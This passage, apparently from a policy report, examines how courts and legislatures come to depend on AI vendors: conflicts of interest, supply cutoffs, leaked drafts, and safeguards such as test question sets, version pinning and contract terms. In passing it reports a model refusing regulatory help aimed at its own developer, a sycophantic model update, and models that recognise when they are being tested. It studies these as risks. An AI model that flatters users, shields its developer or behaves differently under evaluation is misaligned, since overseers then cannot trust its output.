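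The supplier can also be a government body. Sharp notes that a model the executive buys for the courts may reflect executive priorities even if nobody acts improperly. Satterthwaite reports that courts in China use AI tools that monitor judges' decisions and encourage judges to conform to the software's output. A court that replaced a commercial product with one from a justice ministry could become less independent, especially in cases against the government.

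### When the vendor is a party to the case

ROSS Intelligence was a startup with an AI search engine for court decisions. In May 2020, Thomson Reuters sued it for copying headnotes, Westlaw's short summaries of the points of law in a case, to train that search engine. ROSS shut down in January 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes (LawSites, 2025) and rejected its fair use defense. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling on September 29, 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), it was the first US appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, though ROSS's product was not generative AI.

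Between those two rulings, Thomson Reuters announced its contract with the federal courts, so it won its appeal in a court that it also supplied. In the Northwestern survey, more federal judges had used Westlaw's AI research tool than any other AI product.

A judge's use of a party's product is not evidence of bias, and nothing suggests that using Westlaw affected either ruling. In 2023, when federal judges were already using Westlaw, Bibas largely refused to rule for Thomson Reuters before trial. He later changed his mind. Critics of the appeals court's ruling object to how it applied copyright law. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied merger, the doctrine that nobody can own the words for an idea if there are only a few ways to express it.

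A possible problem is that a clerk who researched fair use with Westlaw's AI would have relied on one party's software to choose and summarize the cases. Courts don't tell the parties which research tools they use, so ROSS had no way to find out whether this happened. A clerk could address the concern in an afternoon by running the same searches on Lexis.

Such cases can also affect courts' choice of suppliers. ROSS filed an antitrust claim accusing Thomson Reuters of unlawful tying, or making customers who want one product take another. Bibas rejected the claim for lack of evidence, according to *Ross Antitrust Claims Over Westlaw Dismissed*. ROSS is now trying to restart.

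A lawsuit between two companies that want courts as customers may help decide whether courts get another research supplier. Ambrogi (2026), in *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues*, reports that Clio asked a federal court in Virginia on October 22 to rule that it need not supply ROSS with new court decisions. ROSS had paid Casemaker $900,000 for a case database in 2017 and agreed to pay $50,000 a year for updates. Casemaker merged with Fastcase, Fastcase merged with vLex, and Clio bought the combined company in 2025. Clio says ROSS stopped paying in 2020, and ROSS says the contract was only paused.

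Model developers are also litigants. Authors and news publishers, including The New York Times, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their work to train AI models. The cases were combined in a federal court in Manhattan and were still pending in late 2026. Some of the federal judges in the Northwestern survey had used the defendants' products, ChatGPT or Copilot, in their work.

In August 2025, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the US government for $1, while authors were suing the company over pirated books in a federal court in San Francisco. Anthropic made the offer publicly and to whole institutions, which makes it very different from a gift to the judge in that case. The survey suggests that few federal judges have taken it up. But a very low introductory price can create a dependence that costs much more to end, and courts have rules on gifts from litigants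 because favors can look bad even when they don't affect a decision.

### Whether recusal rules reach a judge's software

Recusal means a judge steps aside from a case. US federal law requires it whenever someone might reasonably question her impartiality. The law also lists specific grounds, including personal bias and a financial interest in a party, however small. A judge who owned a single share of Thomson Reuters couldn't have heard the ROSS case, because the company was a party. Using the company's Westlaw service every day wouldn't have disqualified her, because a subscription doesn't give her a share of the company.

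One could argue that the general recusal standard covers software. A reasonable observer might worry if a party's model had drafted the opinion in that party's own case, but probably would not worry about ordinary use of a party's software, since judges already use Microsoft Word to write rulings about Microsoft. If use alone required recusal, hardly any federal judge could hear a case involving Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed judges to decide a case about their own pay because every possible replacement had the same interest. Similar reasoning would presumably apply to a research tool that the whole judiciary uses.

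Courts already have a better approach, which they use for law clerks. If a clerk has a conflict of interest, perhaps because she has accepted a job at one side's law firm, the judge ordinarily keeps her off that case and hears it without her. A court could likewise stop using a supplier's AI in any case where that supplier is a party.

It is harder for a court to keep a party's AI out of a case when the party made the underlying model rather than the product, because the court has to know which models its products use. In 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard Anthropic's challenge to a decision by the Defense Department. The federal courts' contract includes CoCounsel, which Thomson Reuters rebuilt that year around Anthropic's toolkit. A clerk who used the rebuilt version to research that case would have had help from one party's model, and she couldn't have known it from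 the product's name. There is no evidence that anyone did this.

### Vendors' lobbying on AI bills

The companies whose chatbots congressional aides use also try to influence laws about AI. Lawmakers have no general duty to recuse themselves when they use a product from a company that lobbies.

California's Senate Bill 1047, from 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after lawmakers adopted some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. A legislative aide who asked ChatGPT or Claude in August 2024 for the best arguments on each side would have been using the product of a company that had tried to influence the bill.

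Curl and colleagues tested whether a vendor's product would help someone regulate the vendor. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini for existing legislation that could inspire a law narrowly aimed at large technology companies like OpenAI, and it refused. When they asked about Anthropic instead, the model suggested the European Union's Digital Markets Act.

The result is striking, but it compares only two versions of one request, on a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. It also isn't proof that OpenAI wanted to protect itself, because an inconsistently applied general filter against targeting a named organization might explain it. An aide would notice a refusal and could turn to another product. She would be less likely to notice if a model drafted the bill but defined "developer" in a way that left a large gap.

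When AI companies disagree about a bill, as they did over the California bill, an aide can ask models from companies on opposite sides for the same draft and compare the definitions, penalties and exemptions. This comparison won't reveal a preference that all the developers share, such as a dislike of strict liability.

Lobbying is legal, but American lobbyists generally have to register and report what they spend. A chatbot's answer to an aide isn't ordinarily lobbying, but if a company did use its model to promote its position, those reports wouldn't show it.

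### Losing access to a supplier

A supplier can also affect an institution's work if it stops providing a product. Two recent disputes, neither of them about AI drafting of judgments, show how a government can cause this.

#### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The court's judges had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defense minister. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Heise's *Criminal Court* reported that Microsoft had blocked the account. According to Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*, the original report also attributed the block to Microsoft.

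Microsoft gives a different account. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the International Criminal Court (ICC), according to Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Techzine reports that Microsoft said it stayed in contact with the court during the "disconnecting" of Khan's account. Microsoft later apologized to a UK parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the affair and maintained that the ICC had made the decisions about user access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

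In both versions, Khan lost his email account after the sanctions and the court as a whole kept its service, but the versions differ on who made the decision. If Microsoft's version is right, the court removed its chief prosecutor from its email system while he was under a foreign government's sanctions. That would still be a loss of institutional independence, though the pressure would have come from Washington rather than from Microsoft.

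Khan was a prosecutor, but the United States later sanctioned four of the court's judges, in June 2025. A sanctioned judge who drafted with an American AI product might lose it along with her email. She could replace the email account in a day, but replacing research, templates and drafts saved in a specialized system would take longer. Satterthwaite therefore warns states not to accept contracts under which they must keep paying a license fee or lose access to their own data.

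#### The US Defense Department and Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on February 26. On March 3, he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

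Anthropic challenged two supply chain risk designations in separate courts under different laws and got opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

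On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the decision. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. For now, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its systems.

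In the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, a federal court accepted that a large customer could reasonably fear a developer's control over its model, even without proof that the developer had misused that control. The case also shows how hard a government can press a vendor over the terms on which it offers a model. Anthropic refused, which is some evidence that vendors can resist such pressure, but it lost Defense Department business as a result.

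The order to remove Claude doesn't apply to courts or Congress, but it could still affect them if companies that sell to both the Defense Department and the courts found it simpler to drop Claude from every product. Nothing suggests that this has happened. If it did, a court whose drafting tool used Claude might have no more than the Pentagon's 180 days to test a replacement, and many courts take longer than that to approve a new product.

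### Who can see an unpublished draft

Courts keep drafts secret because they show how a judge is leaning before she has committed to a decision. In May 2022, Politico published a draft of the Supreme Court's opinion overturning *Roe v. Wade*, and protests outside justices' homes followed within days. A stock trader could make a lot of money from a draft in a merger case. In an ordinary lawsuit, a party that knew it was about to lose would settle.

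A clerk who drafts with an AI product sends the text to at least one company and often two, the product's seller and the model's developer. Her request can reveal the ruling, for instance if she asks for "an order granting the motion," even if she enters no sealed or personal information. Judge Wingate said that his clerk gave Perplexity only public information from the docket, but a company can still learn about a court's thinking from what a clerk asks it to write.

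Business contracts typically limit how long a vendor keeps the text that courts and legislatures submit, who may read it and whether it may be used to train a model. These terms greatly reduce the risk if the vendor follows them. There is no publicly known case of a vendor reading a judge's draft for its own advantage. Consumer accounts offer less protection, and parties other than the vendor might also obtain the text.

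In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the New York copyright cases against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer accounts but not enterprise ones. A clerk who deleted a draft from her personal account in the summer of 2025 might therefore have left a copy on OpenAI's servers. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Removing a name would do little to disguise a draft that named the parties to a case.

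The risk is greatest when the vendor has a stake in the outcome. If a clerk working on the copyright cases against OpenAI polished a draft in ChatGPT, she would be sending it to a defendant. Similarly, an aide who used Copilot for an amendment about Microsoft's cloud contracts would be sending the text to Microsoft. The harm is usually smaller in a legislature because lobbyists often see draft bills, but the aide would normally choose which lobbyists see them.

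### Orders that the winning side wrote

American judges have long signed text written by lawyers with an obvious interest in it, and the Supreme Court has set rough limits on the practice.

In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a woman who had applied to run a North Carolina city's recreation program said the city had passed her over because of her sex. The trial judge ruled for her in a short memo, then asked her lawyer to write the detailed findings. The city objected at length, and the judge's final version differed considerably from the lawyer's draft. The Supreme Court criticized judges who copy a party's findings word for word, but it held that even copied findings are the judge's own and that an appeals court may reject them only if they are clearly wrong.

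In *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), Lawrence Jefferson, a Georgia prisoner on death row, argued that his lawyers should have investigated a childhood head injury. The judge asked the state's lawyers to write the order against Jefferson without telling Jefferson's side. The judge then signed it unchanged, although it described testimony from a witness who had never testified. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower court hadn't properly considered whether the order's findings deserved the usual deference, but it didn't decide whether those findings were valid.

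People wrote the order in *Jefferson* long before chatbots, though its false witness resembles an AI hallucination. *Jefferson* and *Anderson* differ mainly in procedure. In *Anderson*, the judge decided before the findings were drafted, both sides knew who was writing them, and the loser could object before they became final. Jefferson's side didn't know that the state's lawyers were writing the order, so it had no chance to object before the judge signed it.

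As with the *Jefferson* order, the parties usually don't know about an AI draft in chambers and can't comment on it. The AI draft is less worrying in one respect, because the model isn't one side's paid advocate. But the judge in *Jefferson* knew whose interests the text served and could have read it with suspicion, while a judge has less reason to be suspicious of a draft that appears neutral.

A lawyer for the winning side can also use AI to draft the judge's order, as the prosecutor did in the Georgia murder case described earlier. Such an order can combine the lawyer's slant with the model's mistakes, but the other side can check it if the judge shows it to them before signing it.

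### Bills copied from interest groups

Legislatures have borrowed text for even longer. In 2019, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity reported that over eight years state lawmakers had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation. More than 2,100 became law. Businesses and advocacy groups had written many of the model bills. The New York Times found in 2013 that recommendations from the bank Citigroup were reflected in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a U.S. House bill on financial trading.

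| | Order written by a party | Bill from an interest group | AI draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the words | The winning side's lawyer | The group's lawyers or lobbyists | The model, within limits set by the vendor and the user |
| Whose interest it serves | Obvious | Usually clear once the source is known | Often unclear |
| Who knows the source | The judge, and usually both sides | The sponsor, if the group was open about it | The user, and sometimes nobody else |
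| Who can object first | Usually the losing side | Other lawmakers and the public | Parties or lawmakers, but often without knowing the source |
| How far the same text can spread | One case | Several states | Any institution that uses the model |

Bills copied from interest groups already have the two features that cause most concern about AI drafts, an undisclosed source and wide use. One possible reason to tolerate copied bills but object to AI drafts is that an interest group wants a particular law, so opponents who identify the group can usually guess what the bill is meant to do. Opponents learn much less from knowing that a bill came from Claude or ChatGPT, because the user may have asked for every provision, or the model may have supplied a definition that nobody chose.

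Disclosure would therefore help less with an AI draft than with a copied bill, unless it included the request given to the AI as well as the product's name. Disclosing a judge's request might reveal more about her private thinking than courts have ever required.

AI text may also be harder to trace. The journalists found copied bills by using software to search nearly a million bills for matching passages. If lawmakers in ten states ask a model for a bill on the same subject, they may get the same exemptions in ten different wordings, which that kind of search could miss. A researcher would have to compare what the bills do, section by section, and then rule out that ten human drafters had copied the idea from one another.

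## Measures that reduce dependence on one supplier

Each measure protects against only some failures. A second vendor lets a court keep working if the first withdraws its product, but the two vendors' models may make the same mistakes. A model on the court's own server can't change suddenly, but it may have been biased from the start. Some cheaper measures, such as rerunning a fixed set of questions, work with whatever supplier a court already has.

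### A court-run platform for comparing models

Ho and Martin propose that the US judiciary run an "AI playground," a secure site where judges and staff can try models from several companies. In July 2026 they spoke to federal judges and administrators at a D.C. Circuit conference, where the most common question was whether and how courts should use AI themselves. They answer that the judiciary needs a safe way to find out what AI does well, and can decide later which tasks to give it.

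The courts would run the site through which judges use the models, including its logins, rules for use and test records. The models would stay on cloud servers, and the courts would get access through contracts negotiated for the whole judiciary. At first, judges might use the site only with public records. A judge would send the same research question to several models, inspect their sources and intermediate steps, and compare the answers with conventional research. The site would record which model and version produced each answer, because an update could make a result impossible to reproduce.

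Ho and Martin tested a model on questions from the oral argument in *TikTok v. Garland*. One question misstated the holding of an important precedent, and the model accepted the false premise and reasoned from it. A judge who has seen this happen will probably word her own questions more carefully.

Ho and Martin also worry that a company could give judges a different product from everyone else's. Uber once identified police regulators and showed them a fake version of its app, with cars that never arrived. Ho and Martin give no example of an AI company doing this. A court platform wouldn't prevent it, since the developer would know the requests came from the judiciary. They therefore want contracts to limit special treatment of judges.

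Stanford's version suggests the platform itself would be cheap. The university lightly modified LibreChat, a free open-source interface, and launched it without a dedicated AI team. Running it now takes one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors. The models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month for nearly 40,000 people, or less than $3 per person per month. Courts would probably pay more per person, because case files are long and courts have stricter security requirements.

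State courts already have a more limited version. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) and the Thomson Reuters Institute launched a secure test site for judges and court staff in January 2025, according to NCSC's *AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff* (2025). The site's main tool uses ChatGPT inside NCSC's Microsoft cloud, and NCSC's *AI sandbox* page says that users may have to leave that cloud to try other commercial products. Staff can use the site to learn what a chatbot does but can't easily compare models from different companies there.

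### Contracts with several vendors

A legislature or court can also give its staff several vendors' products for daily work. The US Senate has approved Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available*. However, products from different vendors may still run on the same developer's models. When New York's courts listed their approved tools in 2025, Copilot Chat ran on a model from OpenAI, which also develops ChatGPT.

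A dispute over Claude in early 2026 shows why courts and legislatures should hold their own contracts. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US executive agencies, made a deal with Anthropic. GSA (2025) told judicial and legislative bodies that they could buy Claude on the same terms through their own purchasing channels. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A GSA official said the deal was over, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), and GSA dropped Anthropic from its main list of suppliers. After a federal court paused the president's order on March 26, GSA (2026) restored Anthropic to the list.

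A court or congressional office that relied on the executive branch's deal could have lost the deal's terms because of a dispute it had no part in, though nothing in these accounts shows that a court lost a drafting tool.

Staff have to use the second vendor's product regularly, because a clerk who has never opened it can't switch to it in a day. That means paying for two subscriptions, two security reviews and two sets of training. Having both products protects well against a shutdown or a sudden price increase, but less well against errors, since different companies' models often make the same ones.

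### Models that the institution runs itself

A court can keep a copy of an open-weight model on its own server, so that the developer can't read the court's drafts, change the copy or switch it off.

Brazil's courts have tried hardest to build their own tools. The National Council of Justice's survey, *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), found 157 AI projects in 43 courts, 56 of which generate text such as draft orders and judgments. Court staff developed 99 of the projects without outside partners. The courts host 104 on their own servers and 33 in a public cloud. The larger systems include Maria at the Supreme Court and Logos at the Superior Court of Justice (Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, 2025).

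The server figure probably overstates their independence, because an application running on a court's server can still send every request to an outside company's model. The survey doesn't report which language models the projects use. Macedo's University of Brasília dissertation on AI at the Supreme Court lists dependence on foreign technology among the court's critical challenges. Macedo argues that courts could adapt open models with fewer computing resources by using techniques such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

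An institution can install a model on its own server, as a district prosecutors' office in Tianjin did with a DeepSeek model, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Running the model well is harder because it takes equipment and people. In the Brazilian survey, courts cited technical limits as a main obstacle for 60 projects, data quality or availability for 60, and a shortage of specialists for 49. A court that controls its own model still has to test it to know how well it works. Only 32 projects in the survey had performance measures that someone tracked regularly, and 48 had no formal measures.

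Having its own AI tool doesn't stop people in a court from using others. The Superior Court of Justice (STJ) was already using its own tool, Logos, when its technology committee met in May 2026. The committee still stressed the need for rules on outside AI tools, according to the STJ's *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação* (2026).

#### Whether a self-run model is good enough

Ho and Martin object that a court running its own model has to settle for a smaller, open one. They say the gap between open and leading commercial models seems to be closing, and mention the open model Kimi K3, but they consider its future uncertain.

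The weakness matters less for simple tasks, such as sorting court decisions by area of law, which is much easier than writing them. *LegalBench-BR* (2026) tested models on sorting Brazilian decisions this way. A small Portuguese-language model, further trained for the task, needed about a quarter of a second per decision on an ordinary processor and had no usage fee. Anthropic's Claude Haiku would cost about $150 a month for 10,000 cases. The saving is so small that confidentiality is the better reason to choose the local model.

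A court could use a local model for sealed files and a stronger commercial one for research on public law. The European Parliament's EPGenAI Hub already offers both kinds.

#### Who controls a public model

A model built with public money can leave courts dependent on a government instead of a company. Germany is developing one for its justice system because court files are too sensitive to send to outside providers, according to TUM's *Generative Language Model for the Judiciary (GSJ)*. The project began in early 2023. Papers published by Landtag NRW, the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, put the trial of a prototype in the first three quarters of 2026. The parties to the cooperation contract are two state justice ministries and two universities, but no court. The ministries are part of the executive, and the state is often a litigant.

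*AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) describes Faxin, a model owned by China's Supreme People's Court, which introduced it in November 2024. Its training data came from court databases, one of which holds almost 160 million decisions. Faxin builds on MiniCPM, which derives from Alibaba's Qwen. According to marketing material, Faxin "steadfastly upholds a correct political orientation."

Faxin's promoters advertise political loyalty as a design goal, which is strong evidence that a state can build a legal model with that goal. This doesn't show that Faxin has changed who wins a case, and Sprick found no published test results for the model.

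Local courts in Shenzhen, China, also use an AI system to generate reasoning for judgments and retrieve precedents (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2025). Judges there handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, according to *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026). The court, which supplied these figures, says dozens more cities will adopt the system. Judges with this many cases have little time to question a draft, regardless of who owns the model.

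A public model would be safer if the courts controlled its budget, training and updates, and if outsiders could test it. Those conditions help only where the courts are independent.

### Pinned versions and a fixed set of questions

Version pinning keeps one version of a model in use until the institution decides to change it, which prevents a silent update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic. Developers often offer dated versions to companies that build on their models, so a court would usually have to ask its legal software company to request one.

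If a court pins its AI system to one model version on someone else's server, it can use that version only until the developer retires it. Pinning also doesn't cover the seller's system prompt or search ranking unless the contract includes them, and it preserves the version's faults along with its strengths. With an open-weight model, a court can keep the same version for as long as it likes.

A court that has to accept updates can still test them. Its lawyers could, for example, write 200 questions to which they know the answers, mostly from closed cases. Some would contain traps, such as a real case with an invented holding or a file that won't open. Others would ask about points on which trial judges disagree, and a correct answer would have to report both views.

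The court first runs the 200 questions several times on the current version. About 170 answers are correct each time, and on average 8 switch between right and wrong from one run to the next. The court therefore decides to review any update after which 16 or more answers switch. If each answer has an independent 4 percent chance of switching, an update that made no real difference would trigger a review less than 1 time in 100.

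After an update, the model gets 172 questions right, two more than before. Behind that small gain, 22 answers have switched, 12 from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. A lawyer reads all 22 and finds that seven of the new errors are in wage disputes and that all seven favor the employer. If such errors were equally likely to favor either side, all seven would favor the same side about 1 time in 64. This is suspicious but doesn't prove bias, because anyone who checks enough subjects will find a pattern by chance. The court can stay on the old version, write forty more questions about wages and ask the vendor what changed.

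#### What the test would miss

The test often misses rare faults. An update that spoils 1 answer in 100 would change about two of the 200, which the court couldn't distinguish from ordinary variation. If it spoils only 1 answer in 1,000, perhaps those about a single statute, the chance that none of the 200 will change is 82 percent. Someone who deliberately altered a model's treatment of that statute would very likely get past the test.

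Comparing two versions of a model on the same questions reveals only differences between them. If both versions omit a line of wage rulings that the lawyers who wrote the questions also didn't know about, the answers will look stable and correct. Short questions don't show whether a model will overlook a hospital record on page 212 of a file. Some models now show signs of recognizing tests, so the questions should look like ordinary requests and stay unpublished.

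Answer keys can also be incomplete. In a 43-page appendix to a 2010 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer listed federal officials the president can't freely remove. Ho and Martin report that Stanford's statutory research program found 93 percent of them in less than an hour, along with at least eight more who plausibly met his criteria. A court that tested the program against Breyer's list would have counted those additions as errors.

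An answer key can also reflect the politics of the people who wrote it. Sprick describes a question in LawBench, a Chinese legal test, that asks which option is not part of the socialist rule of law, and the correct answer is "openness and fairness."

One lawyer would need about five weeks to write the set of questions, at an hour per question. Reading 22 changed answers might take a day. Using another model to mark the answers would save time, but GPT-4o gave high marks to judgments that Polish examiners had failed. The court should also rerun the questions on a schedule, since vendors don't announce every update.

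Courts have begun this kind of testing. NCSC's *Responsible by design*, a training session on public-facing AI tools, advises testing before and after launch and discusses acceptable error rates. Los Angeles officials told Mihalovich and Johnson that they would evaluate Learned Hand every quarter by the standards they apply to law clerks, but didn't explain in detail how. A small court could get help from a group at Duke Law that audits legal AI tools and gives priority to courts and nonprofits. Several courts could also share one set of test questions, which would spread the cost without requiring them to use the same model.

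### Two independent drafts

In paired drafting, a second model or a clerk writes a draft without seeing the first, and someone examines the differences. This is meant to catch omissions, which a citation check can't detect.

In the eviction case described earlier, the model's draft focuses on whether the tenant received proper notice. A clerk who has read the file writes her own half page on whether the tenant's hospital stay excused her absence. The judge now knows there are two possible questions and can check the hospital record before deciding. She should compare the facts, precedents and breadth of the rule in each draft, as well as the result, because two drafts can reach the same result for different reasons.

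A clerk is a better second drafter than another model if she writes her draft before seeing the first model's. Suppose the first model's drafts omit something decisive in 50 of 1,000 cases. Under the earlier illustrative figures for two reviewers with closely related blind spots, a second model would repeat 31 of those omissions, and comparing the drafts would reveal the other 19. A clerk who missed things equally often, but for unrelated reasons, would repeat two or three, and the comparison would reveal about 47.

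The evidence for paired drafting is indirect. *LegalBench-BR* found that two commercial models both tended to classify cases as civil by default, while the small model trained on balanced examples did not. A court choosing a second model might therefore do better with a different kind of model than with another general-purpose one. However, the experiment only tested how models classify cases, and drafts can go wrong in many more ways.

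Drafting everything twice would use up most of the time AI saves. A court could instead write two drafts in one case in twenty, chosen at random, and for every ruling on a question that higher courts haven't settled. A legislature could write two drafts of a bill's definitions and exemptions, which are short and decide whom the law covers.

### Logs and disclosure

For each ruling a model helped write, a useful log would record the product, the model version, the request, the documents the search returned and the first draft. If a court discovered in 2028 that a model had misread a statute throughout 2026, it could use the log to find the rulings that might be affected. The log wouldn't prevent the error, but without it the court would have to recheck every ruling from that year or leave them all unchecked.

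Judges have good reason to resist a log of their requests to the AI model. Their requests can reveal a ruling before they announce it, and a series of requests can show a judge changing her mind. Court administrators could use the log to monitor her, and a losing party could demand to see it. If judges expect that, some will use AI on their own phones, where the court has no log.

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) requires courts to log AI use automatically, but it also requires the systems they buy to offer the option of not storing prompts, or of deleting them. A court can meet both requirements if it keeps the log itself and the vendor stores nothing.

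A court could also split its log of AI use into two parts. The case file would list the product, version, date and task, which reveal almost nothing about how the judge was leaning. The requests and drafts would go into a sealed archive that only a higher court could open, for a stated reason. The court would have to keep the archive for years, because errors can take a long time to correct. The invented precedents in the Mumbai insolvency case stood for 22 months before India's Supreme Court threw out the rulings.

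Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) gives the bar association, prosecutors, public defenders and government lawyers access to audit and monitoring reports on courts' AI systems. With this kind of access, the parties to a case may not need to see the systems' logs themselves, because lawyers who represent many clients are more likely than a single litigant to notice, for example, that a tool keeps favoring landlords.

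#### Telling the parties and the public

Disclosing AI use in a ruling gives the losing side a reason to check for errors typical of AI. Most courts let the judge decide whether to disclose it. In California, the Los Angeles and Riverside courts refused to tell Mihalovich and Johnson whether plaintiffs knew that the courts were testing the AI tool Learned Hand on their cases. Los Angeles did say that it used only motions that judges had already decided.

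The confidentiality objection is weaker for disclosing AI use than for logs, because a statement such as "The court used this product to search for precedents" does not reveal how the judge reasoned. A more practical objection is that losing parties would attack any ruling that mentioned AI, so judges would either avoid the tools or not admit to using them.

California judges often issue a tentative ruling before a hearing. Putting the note on that ruling could help because both sides could check the draft while the judge can still change it, whereas a note on the final order leaves them only an appeal. The losing side in *Anderson*, the case about findings written by the winner's lawyer, had the same opportunity to check a draft.

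A bill's sponsor could state in its explanatory note which provisions a model drafted. She wouldn't have to reveal her talks with legislative counsel, and the bill's text is public anyway. But such a note depends on honest reporting and does little to undo the draft's influence on people who have already read it.

### Contract terms

The contract with the vendor determines whether a court can use most of these measures. Brazil's resolution, which binds courts when they buy language models, and Ho and Martin's proposal both list contract terms, but neither list is complete.

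| Term | In Brazil's resolution | In Ho and Martin's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice of changes | No explicit duty on the vendor | Notice of material model changes and security incidents |
| Access to system prompts | Not named, but users must have access to the AI's "premises" and method | Not named |
| Training on the court's data | Limited by data protection law and to authorized purposes; sealed data only if anonymized | Prohibited |
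| Storage of prompts | Option not to store them, or to delete them | No retention |
| Audit | Court may require an outside audit or reports on data security | Limits on which of the provider's staff can see prompts |
| Exit | Termination if the company breaks Brazilian law or defies its courts | Not named |

The audit right in Brazil's contracting rules mainly covers data security. A vendor could pass such an audit with a model that consistently favored employers. A court that wants to examine the model's answers should ask for the right to run its own tests and publish the results. It should also ask for a copy of the system prompt each time it changes. Letting only a few court employees read the prompt, under a confidentiality agreement, would meet much of the objection a vendor may raise that it is a trade secret.

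A right to cancel does not help a court if the supplier withdraws first, so the contract should also require several months of continued service and a copy of the court's templates, logs and saved research in a format other software can open. The vendor may be unable to meet these terms if a government orders it to stop, so the court should also keep its question set and templates outside the vendor's system.

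A buyer's bargaining power limits what these measures can achieve. Ho and Martin want the US judiciary to buy as one customer, but note that even its combined spending might be small compared with that of a mid-sized company with engineers. A county court has far less influence, but it can still vet AI tools before signing a contract, using the questionnaire in NCSC's *Due diligence survey*.

The people who will use the product should also see the terms. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge who chairs a judicial technology committee, told Mihalovich and Johnson that until recently she hadn't known the court might eventually use Learned Hand beyond civil cases. Ethical limits keep judges there out of contract negotiations, since a judge who bargains with a company may later hear its case. But the court could still show judges a draft contract.

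### Bans and private accounts

A court can avoid depending on any vendor by banning AI in chambers. Ho and Martin accept that a ban reduces the immediate risks where a court lacks secure tools or training. But they object that lawyers will keep using AI, so judges would understand less and less about how lawyers produce their arguments. A ban is also hard to define now that an ordinary Google search can return an AI-written answer.

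A ban on AI drafting may not hold. Judge Neals's chambers prohibited ChatGPT, but someone used it anyway, which led to his faulty opinion. An intern or clerk who breaks a ban is likely to use a personal account, which leaves the court without a log, a contract or a choice of version. Even if the user turns off training in the account's settings, the company may still keep the conversations for abuse reviews, use them to personalize later answers or change its terms.

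A narrower ban is easier to defend. A court could forbid AI for sealed files and for deciding unsettled questions, and provide an approved tool for summaries and timelines. That tool has to be good enough that staff don't prefer the chatbot on their phones. This is a problem for a court that buys or runs a weak one to avoid depending on a single supplier.
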